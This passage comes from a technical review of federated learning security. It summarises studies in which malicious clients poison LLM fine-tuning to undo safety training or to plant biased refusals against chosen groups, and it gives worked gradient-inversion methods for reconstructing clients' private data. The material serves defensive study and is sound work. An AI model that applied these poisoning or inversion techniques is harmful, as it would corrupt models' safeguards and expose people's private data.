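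The test is reassuring about a few malicious patients, but much less so about a malicious hospital employee. Someone who can edit one hospital's database controls all its patients' records, or 10% of the total in a federation of ten equal hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested only untargeted attacks. They acknowledge that if organisations remove mislabelled records, an attacker could switch to subtly altered examples with correct labels, but they leave such attacks to later work. An attacker might also target one rare disease by corrupting only its records, much as the backdoors targeted rare images, with little effect on average accuracy.

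### Whether contracts keep members honest

The claim about malicious updates rests on argument alone. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a model poisoner would have to break into a large organisation and stay there throughout training. They add that members have signed contracts and that professionals maintain their software. In the scenarios they find plausible, several members collude and risk a breach of contract, or one member hacks others and risks prosecution. They distinguish such a break-in from the large data breaches in the news, which they describe as brief and limited to stealing information.

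In a federation of ten, an attacker doesn't need to collude with other members, since a single member already has a tenth of the weight. Professional maintenance also gives little protection against an employee who runs the training software, because that employee doesn't need to break in. The review's point about insiders at app makers applies at least as well to hospitals.

Some intrusions have also gone beyond stealing information. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, the thieves hid their transfers with malware that altered payment software. The attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into updates for its customers and went unnoticed for more than a year, until December 2020. Both attacks required the kind of access that the review considers unlikely, though neither involved federated learning. Both were also difficult and took skill,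 and such attackers would need a good reason to put the same effort into making a hospital's model worse.

A member that competes with the others has a clearer motive. The review's warning about sabotage between companies may apply directly to banks that train a model together. A bank that poisons the shared model also damages its own copy, but it could quietly use a separate model trained on its own data. The contract deters this only if the other members can prove what happened. That is hard when honest members' data differ and the loss of accuracy is small, and harder when secure aggregation hides each member's updates.

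Contracts are even less help against honest mistakes. If one hospital records blood glucose in millimoles per litre while the others use milligrams per decilitre, its values will be about 18 times too small, and it may send misleading updates in every round. A simple check on the range of values would probably catch the error before training, whereas norm bounding would only limit the damage.

### Harmful text in federated fine-tuning

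Small federations can also fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on the members' own text. Clients usually do this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. When B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two matrices that form the correction contain 65,536 numbers in total. Clients send only these two matrices to the server.

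A malicious client can undo a model's safety training during federated fine-tuning through data poisoning alone. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The pairs came from a public dataset, BeaverTails, or were written by another language model.

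Three of the federation's ten clients were malicious, and each client had 500 examples. The federation fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 over 100 rounds, with the server picking three clients per round. Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model harmful requests and used MD-Judge, another language model, to classify its answers as safe or unsafe. Without an attack, 66% of answers were safe. With the attack, this fell to 26% or 11%, depending on the source of the harmful text, while the model's score for ordinary helpfulness hardly changed.

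Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models in *Safe-FedLLM*, again with ten clients and three taking part in each round. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, two malicious clients reduced the share of safe answers from 76% to 21% or 16%. The next table shows both studies' results when three clients were malicious and the honest ones trained on LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

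| Study | Harmful text | Safe answers, no attack | Under attack, plain averaging | Under attack, best robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Public dataset | 66% | 26% | 28% (Krum) |
| Ye and colleagues | Written by a model | 66% | 11% | 17% (Krum) |
| Tao and colleagues | Public dataset | 76% | 15% | 21% (Multi-Krum) |
| Tao and colleagues | Written by a model | 76% | 12% | 15% (Multi-Krum) |

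Ye and colleagues tested six robust aggregation rules, and Tao and colleagues tested seven. None came close to restoring safe behaviour. In the 2026 tests, no rule was meaningfully better than plain averaging when the honest clients used a different set of conversations, WildChat.

### Why the aggregation rules did so badly

Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients teach the model nearly the same thing, to answer requests directly and in detail. When the researchers compared the directions of clients' updates, the malicious updates did not form a separate group. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

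The small rounds were probably another reason. With three malicious clients among ten and three chosen at random each round, malicious clients would be the majority in about 18 of the 100 rounds. Krum's guarantee doesn't allow for even one attacker in a round of three. These rules would have a better chance with hospitals that all take part in every round. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) used two malicious clients out of ten, with everyone in every round, and reports that existing defenses stopped ordinary attacks on a model's safety. The attacks weren't identical, though, since some relied on a trigger phrase, and the honest clients also trained on safety examples. Running Ye and colleagues' attack with all ten clients in every round would help show whether the small rounds were a reason the defenses failed.

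None of these three studies reports a test of plain norm bounding. The closest is Tao and colleagues' test of FLAME, a defense that filters updates by direction, clips the rest and adds noise. FLAME raised the share of safe answers by 3 or 4 points when honest clients used LMSYS-Chat and slightly lowered it when they used WildChat. There is little reason to expect clipping alone to do better, because a malicious client that trains for as many steps and on as many examples as everyone else will probably send an update of ordinary length.

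Tao and colleagues' defense suggests that an update's direction matters more than its length for detecting malicious updates. Before the federation starts, they train a simple classifier on labelled honest and malicious updates, all rescaled to length 1. With three malicious clients, the best version restored the share of safe answers to 77% or 79% and added only 3% to training time. A classifier trained on similar attacks can therefore recognise malicious updates that a general outlier test misses.

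The main weakness of the result is that the classifier was trained on the same two sources of harmful text that the test attackers used, although not on the same examples. The classifier also requires every client to start LoRA from the same random values, and it may need retraining for each new model. The server has to read individual updates. In the best version, each client trains a second adapter just for inspection, so a client that controls its own software could presumably send a clean adapter for inspection and a poisoned one for averaging.

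### A model that refuses the wrong people

An attacker can also train a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party, as the malicious clients do in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. The federation in that paper had ten clients, each with 500 examples, and trained Llama 2 for 30 rounds.

With one malicious client, the model refused 59% of questions about the targets on average when the client only poisoned its data, and 66% when the client also changed its training objective. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics. With two malicious clients, it refused 95% to 98% of questions about the Democratic Party. It still refused 92% to 96% when Multi-Krum was used, even though two attackers among ten clients is well within Krum's guarantee. Three newer defenses did about as badly. The model remained helpful on other subjects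 and still gave safe answers to at least 85% of harmful requests.

The paper offers a mathematical reason why refusals are easy to teach. Suppose the model now refuses a question with probability p, and the attacker wants to raise this to α. The smallest necessary change in the model's distribution of answers, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence, is

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

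If p is 1% and α is 90%, this is 3.8. Teaching the model a specific kind of answer that it now gives one time in a million would require a change of at least 12.1. A safety-trained model already refuses some requests, so the attacker only has to make it refuse more often.

In a test with Multi-Krum, the refusal attackers' updates had smaller norms than those of honest clients. Norm bounding with a limit loose enough to leave honest updates unaffected would therefore not affect these malicious updates either.

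### Harmful text without an attacker

Ordinary users might weaken a model's safety by accident, since the private messages it is trained on can contain threats, insults or dangerous instructions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *FedDetox* with ten clients, two of which took part in each round, and a safety-trained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. About 40% of the training examples were harmful. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 11% to 31%.

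They then gave each client a small classifier to check its examples before training. The classifier has 25 million parameters and was trained mainly to imitate a much larger safety model. When clients dropped the flagged examples, the finished model answered 26% of harmful requests. When they kept the flagged requests and trained the model to refuse them, it answered 14%. The filter only partly prevented a loss of truthfulness. On a truthfulness test, the model scored 46% after training on clean data, 34% after training on the mixed data and 39% with the filter.

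These results are good evidence that checking data can help, but weaker evidence about how often accidents would cause this much harm. Zhu and colleagues created some of the harmful examples by swapping the better and worse answers in pairs that people had ranked. Bad data that gets in by accident, such as an angry email, doesn't normally come with a label marking abuse as the better answer. A malicious client could skip the filter, so it suits organisations that want to cooperate but may have bad data.

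### Safeguards for a small federation

Contracts cost little and can require members to check their data, keep records and accept investigations. The evidence that they prevent poisoning is an argument about incentives by Shejwalkar and colleagues. This argument is plausible for executives but weaker for disgruntled employees or outside intruders.

Audit logs would make the contract easier to enforce, and for a language model they need not take much storage. Tao and colleagues' adapters for Llama 3.1 had 3.4 million parameters, so at four bytes each, ten members' updates over 100 rounds would take about 14 gigabytes. If the finished model misbehaved, the members could retrain it ten times, leaving out a different member each time. One training run took Tao and colleagues about two and a half hours, which suggests about 26 hours for all ten on similar equipment. Retraining once for each participant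 would be infeasible with a million phones. Even with ten members, the method could identify a single bad member, but if there were two, removing either one might change little. None of these studies tests audit logs, so the case for them rests on this reasoning. Keeping readable updates also means giving up the secrecy of secure aggregation.

There is better evidence for testing and repairing the model before release, and neither method requires the server to inspect anyone's updates. Anyone who tried a standard list of harmful requests would notice a fall in safe answers from 66% to 26%. Ye and colleagues repaired the model by training it on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful behaviour for 500 steps. The share of safe answers rose to 84% or 83% with examples written by another language model, which was higher than before the attack. It reached 73% with examples written by the damaged model,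 and only 44% or 34% with examples from an existing dataset.

The same repair seems unlikely to work on refusals. In a test outside federated learning, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* took a model that refused questions about the Democratic Party and trained it further on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes over the data, the model still refused 26% of those questions. Training on answers to the refused questions might work better, since the cricket examples weren't designed to remove the bias, but the operator would first have to know which questions the model refuses.

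Testers could check for this attack before release by asking the model the same questions about different groups and comparing how often it refuses. One malicious client in ten produced a gap of about 60 percentage points, which 50 questions per group would easily reveal. The difficulty is choosing which groups and topics to test. In another experiment outside federated learning, poisoning 0.2% of the training data made models refuse about three-quarters of questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. A tester who asked only about the party's other policies could miss this.

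## When the server tries to read clients' data

An audit log for a group of hospitals works only if the server keeps updates it can read. This creates a new risk, because an update can reveal the data that produced it. In an attack called gradient inversion, the server reconstructs a client's training examples from that client's update.

### From an update back to an image

The server can do this exactly if the network starts with a linear layer that has a bias, and the client takes one training step on one example. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, a review that also tests the attacks, give the formula. Neuron i computes W_i·x + b_i from the input x. If g_i is the rate at which the loss L changes with that output, then

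$$\nabla_{W_i} L = g_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{b_i} L = g_i, \qquad x = \frac{\nabla_{W_i} L}{\nabla_{b_i} L}$$

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and g_i is −0.4. The client sends (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias, and dividing the weight values by the bias value gives back the image. If the client also trains on a second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), with a g_i of −0.1, the division gives (0.32, 0.74, 0.46), a blend of the two. But the server gets a clean image from any neuron that only one image activates.

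Norm bounding doesn't help here. It multiplies both gradients by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

Most image networks don't start with such a layer, so the server has to search. It starts with random pixels x, computes the gradient they would produce, and keeps adjusting them to solve

$$\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla L(x^*, y^*),\, \nabla L(x, y)\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x)$$

Here x\* and y\* are the client's real images and labels, y is the server's version of the labels, and D measures the distance between the two gradients. The term ω penalises unnatural images, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Guo and colleagues ran the search for 24,000 steps.

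A server that only watches can do all this while following the protocol, so clients can't detect it. A malicious server changes the model it sends out to make the updates leak more, and clients may be able to detect that change.

### What the early attacks assumed

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) re-examined a leading 2020 attack that could recover up to 100 small images or one large one. They found that the attack relied on two pieces of information that a real server may not have.

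Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. These numbers are private, but the attack's code gave them to the attacker. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only averages over the whole of training, the reconstructions of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost some detail, and the reconstruction of a single large photograph became unrecognisable.

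The attack also assumed that the server knew the labels. A server can work out the label of a single image from its gradient, but with the methods available in 2021 it couldn't tell how many images in a batch shared a label. With ten classes, a batch of 16 always contains repeats. Guo and colleagues later found that repeated labels make the search harder even when the server knows the labels. When they reconstructed four CIFAR-10 images, the typical pixel was off by about 8% of the brightness range if the images had different labels and by 20% if all four shared a label.

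Huang and colleagues advised clients to keep their batch statistics to themselves. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that sharing even a running average can be enough to give them away. After one local step, the new average is a mixture of the old average and the batch's own mean, so a server that knows the mixing weight m can calculate

$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{m}$$

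If m is 0.1 and the average moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's mean was 0.80.

### More local steps

Most early attacks assumed that a client sends the gradient from a single step, but clients in federated averaging take several steps before sending an update. *AGIC* (2022) explains that this should protect them because, after T steps on different batches of B images, the server has to recover T × B images from an update no larger than a single-step gradient.

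Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, a systematic review of the attacks. The table shows the results for one attack when the client trained repeatedly on the same few images. The scores are LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so a higher score means a worse reconstruction.

| Local steps | Four CIFAR-10 images | Eight CIFAR-100 images |
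|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Du and colleagues treat reconstructions scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable and conclude that inversion poses only a limited threat in practice. But in the 2021 study, the attack with no defense in place averaged 0.45 on batches of 16, and Huang and colleagues still described the results as visually similar to the originals. The two teams may have computed the score differently, so 0.1 isn't a reliable line between safe and unsafe, and the trend in the table is better evidence.

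Guo and colleagues found that the protection depends on whether the server can imitate the client's training. Their scores for CIFAR-100 use structural similarity, where 1 means an identical image.

| Passes over the data | Batch size | Server imitates the training exactly | Server treats the update as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
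| 5 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Against a server that imitated the training, making five passes over its data protected a client no better than making one. Larger batches helped the server reconstruct the data more accurately, probably because a client with a fixed amount of data then takes fewer steps. Guo and colleagues recommend both larger batches and more local steps, but for such a client the two partly conflict.

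Guo and colleagues still call these reconstructions unsatisfactory, since even the best had a typical pixel error of 17%. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no benefit from knowing the batch size and other settings. With ten mini-batches of CIFAR-10 images, the attack scored 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which attacks image models fine-tuned with LoRA, supports Guo and colleagues. In its tests, imitating the client's steps reduced one attack's squared pixel error by 41% to 47%.

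Du and colleagues argue that a server normally doesn't know a client's training settings. This seems wrong for federations of phones, where the operator usually writes the client software and chooses the step size, batch size and number of passes. The server would know most of the settings, though not the order in which a phone shuffled its examples.

### Larger batches

A large enough batch should be safe, because Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch produces exactly the same gradient. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.7 million parameters, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the limit is 77 photographs. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it is about 3,800. In practice, the attacks they tested failed well below these limits and worked well only on batches of fewer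 than 30 images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels.

Huang and colleagues also warned in 2021 that batches smaller than 32 were unsafe. But neither figure is a safe minimum any more, at least for clients that send a single gradient. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that a server that only observes can exactly recover 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels. The attack solves for the images directly instead of searching for them, using ideas from codes that repair damaged data. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the server controlled the model's parameters.

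This result doesn't contradict the counting argument, because a network with a wide linear layer can have far more parameters than ResNet-18. The result also applies to a single training step, so it is a much greater concern for an operator who relies on batch size alone than for one whose clients train for many steps.

Du and colleagues also found that inversion works mainly early in training. They trained nine networks for 100 rounds each, and one of them, VGG-11, stopped leaking recognisable images after about 15. Clients that took part in those first 15 rounds are still exposed, because the server already has their updates.

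Convincing pictures aren't always evidence of a leak, either. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that uses an image generator trained on ImageNet, but gave it random noise instead of the client's gradient. The attack still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object, because it had the labels.

Nearly all these tests use images, but keyboard models train on text. In the simple word model that McMahan and colleagues described, extra local steps wouldn't hide which words a person typed, because the update's entries for all other words would stay at zero. Du and colleagues consider the present threat to large language models limited, but note that most attacks on text have been aimed at classifiers rather than at models that generate text.

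### Sending fewer numbers

A client can also prune its update by setting the smallest entries to zero before sending it. This saves bandwidth and removes some of the information the server needs to reconstruct the client's data. The 2019 paper that introduced the search attack suggested removing 70% of the entries. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against a server that knew the labels and the batch statistics.

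| Entries removed | Accuracy | LPIPS, one image | LPIPS, batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Images were still recognisable after the client had removed 90% of the gradient entries. Huang and colleagues concluded that clients might have to remove 99.9%, which lowered accuracy by about 10 points. They got better protection by removing 90% and also training on blends of several private images with randomly flipped pixel signs, which lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

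Du and colleagues had more success with rounding each entry to 2 bits, or four possible values. In a federation of 100 clients, this stopped the attacks on a CIFAR-100 model and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. They say that most of the simple measures they tested maintain accuracy, but they counted a loss of up to 30% as acceptable, so the rounding result is much more useful than the general claim.

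*Learning to Invert* (2022) warns that such tests may give a false sense of security, because a server that knows about the compression can adapt to it. Its attack trains a network to turn gradients directly into data, and the training gradients can be pruned or rounded in the same way as the client's. However, the server needs a separate dataset that resembles the client's data, which is easy to find for faces but harder to find for one hospital's records.

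### Clipping and a little noise

Clipping, the least demanding defense against poisoning, failed to protect privacy by itself in Du and colleagues' tests. Even a limit that significantly reduced accuracy had almost no effect on the attacks. This makes sense because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction, and some search attacks compare only directions.

Noise can protect clients' data from the server only if clients add it before sending their updates. The server normally adds the weak noise that Sun and colleagues proposed against backdoors, after it has received the original updates. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier researchers found that clients needed to add so much noise to stop inversion that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 30%.

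### Servers that alter the model

Larger batches protect clients much less against a malicious server. In one attack that Guo and colleagues tested, Robbing the Fed, the server puts an extra linear layer at the front of the network. Each neuron responds to images brighter than its own cut-off, and the cut-offs are close together. If only one image's brightness falls between two neighbouring cut-offs, the server can recover that image exactly by subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's and dividing as before.

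With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images in a batch, depending on the dataset. About 60 would be expected by chance. If each image is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 gaps, the probability that it has a gap to itself is 0.999⁶³, or about 94%, and 94% of 64 is about 60.

Other attacks change only the parameters. One called Fishing lowers the model's confidence in a chosen class so that an image from that class dominates the gradient, then searches for an image that would produce that gradient. Guo and colleagues found that it worked regardless of batch size, and say that local training for several steps doesn't protect against it. In *Geminio* (2024), the server can describe in words the kind of data to recover.

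Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter. In *Dealing Doubt*, Shi, Kotevska et al. (2024) consider a malicious server realistic and criticize earlier surveys for neglecting it. Du et al. and Guo et al. consider it impractical because clients could easily notice a strange layer or altered parameters. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a detector that examines a model's parameters before local training, and argues that these attacks aren't a serious threat when clients use such checks.

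That argument is convincing for hospitals, which can run their own checks, but much weaker for phones. If the company that runs the server also writes the app, it could cheat by leaving the detector out. An outsider who broke into the server but couldn't change the app would still have to get past the detector.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, which stops it from inverting any single one. But Huang and colleagues point out that the server can still try to invert the sum. When every client sends one gradient, the average equals the gradient of one large batch of everyone's data, ignoring batch normalisation. Ten hospitals that each train on 12 images would produce a batch of 120, which is within the range of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack. The server might recover the scans without knowing which hospital each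 came from. Recovering data is much harder with thousands of phones that each take several training steps.

A malicious server can try to isolate one client's gradient within the sum. Guo and colleagues describe an attack in which the server sends different parameters to different clients. Suppose it gives 49 of 50 clients a neuron with such a low bias that no input can activate it. Their gradients for that neuron are zero, so the sum for that neuron contains only the fiftieth client's gradient. In another attack, LOKI, the server sends each client a different version of a convolutional layer so that it can separate their contributions afterwards.

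Clients could defeat both attacks by checking that everyone has received the same model, for example by comparing a short fingerprint of it. But the server could fill the other 49 places with fake clients, whose updates it would know, and subtract those updates from the sum to find the real client's update. Secure aggregation, like the defenses against poisoning, therefore needs some assurance that enough of the other clients are real.

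### Formal differential privacy

Unlike the measures above, differential privacy doesn't need updating as new attacks appear, because its guarantee limits what any method, including those not yet invented, can learn about one client. How much it protects a client depends on ε and on where the noise is added.

If the server adds the noise, the privacy guarantee holds against people who see the finished model but not against the server. If each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, the guarantee also holds against the server, but the noise accumulates. With 6,500 clients, the total noise would be about 81 times (√6,500) what the server would add.

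Clients can avoid most of this if each adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides everything but the sum. The combination also helps against a server that isolates one client by switching off neurons for the rest, because the other clients still add their noise, but it fails if those clients are fake.

A given amount of noise reduces accuracy much more when there are fewer clients. The noise needed to hide one client is the same whether a round has 20 clients or 6,500, so after averaging it is 325 times larger with 20. Twenty hospitals would probably lose too much accuracy if they tried to hide a whole hospital's contribution. They could instead protect individual patients by having each hospital clip every patient's gradient and add noise before it sends anything. That would also keep patients' data from the server, although a hospital with few patients would lose more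 accuracy.

Gboard is the best-documented deployment. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported guarantees for its language models in terms of a related measure, ρ, with values between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With δ at one in ten billion, ε ranges from about 4.5 to 15.6. One person's data could make a given result up to 90 times as likely for the best-protected model, and nearly 6 million times as likely for the least protected. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks probably learn much less. But the upper end is too loose to guarantee much by itself, so users of those models also depend on the large rounds and on the operator's good behaviour. Pretraining on public data helped keep the models useful despite the noise.

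Only two of those models used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google's server not to look at individual updates. Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google's successor system uses trusted hardware, which could reduce the need for that trust. A sealed processor can combine the data and add the noise before the operator sees anything. Users then have to trust the hardware's maker, and someone has to inspect the code.

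### Hiding updates from the server also hides attackers

Secure aggregation rules out most of the defenses that do better than norm bounding against some attacks. Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust need individual updates, as do audit logs and the classifier that Tao and colleagues used to find harmful fine-tuning. Norm bounding is still possible as long as clients prove the length of their hidden updates.

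An operator could balance privacy and robustness by using secure aggregation within groups and applying a robust rule, such as the median, to the group totals. Suppose 5,000 phones form 100 random groups of 50. Each phone's update is hidden among 50, and a robust rule can still discard suspicious groups. The table shows how many groups would contain at least one attacker.

| Malicious phones | Groups with an attacker, out of 100 |
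|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 5 |
| 1% | About 39 |
| 10% | More than 99 |

If 0.1% of phones are poisoners, the median is taken over mostly honest groups. At 1%, honest groups are still a majority, but a narrow one, and at 10% grouping is useless. Smaller groups would protect better against poisoners but hide each phone's update less well. In a federation of ten hospitals split into groups of two, a hospital that saw its group's total could subtract its own update to recover the other's.

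Some choices help against both inversion and poisoning. Longer local training makes inversion harder for a server that can't simulate that training, and Khan and colleagues found that the same poisoning attacks usually did less damage under federated averaging than when clients sent single gradients. Trusted hardware could also run Multi-Krum on individual updates without showing them to the operator, if it had enough protected memory to store them all.
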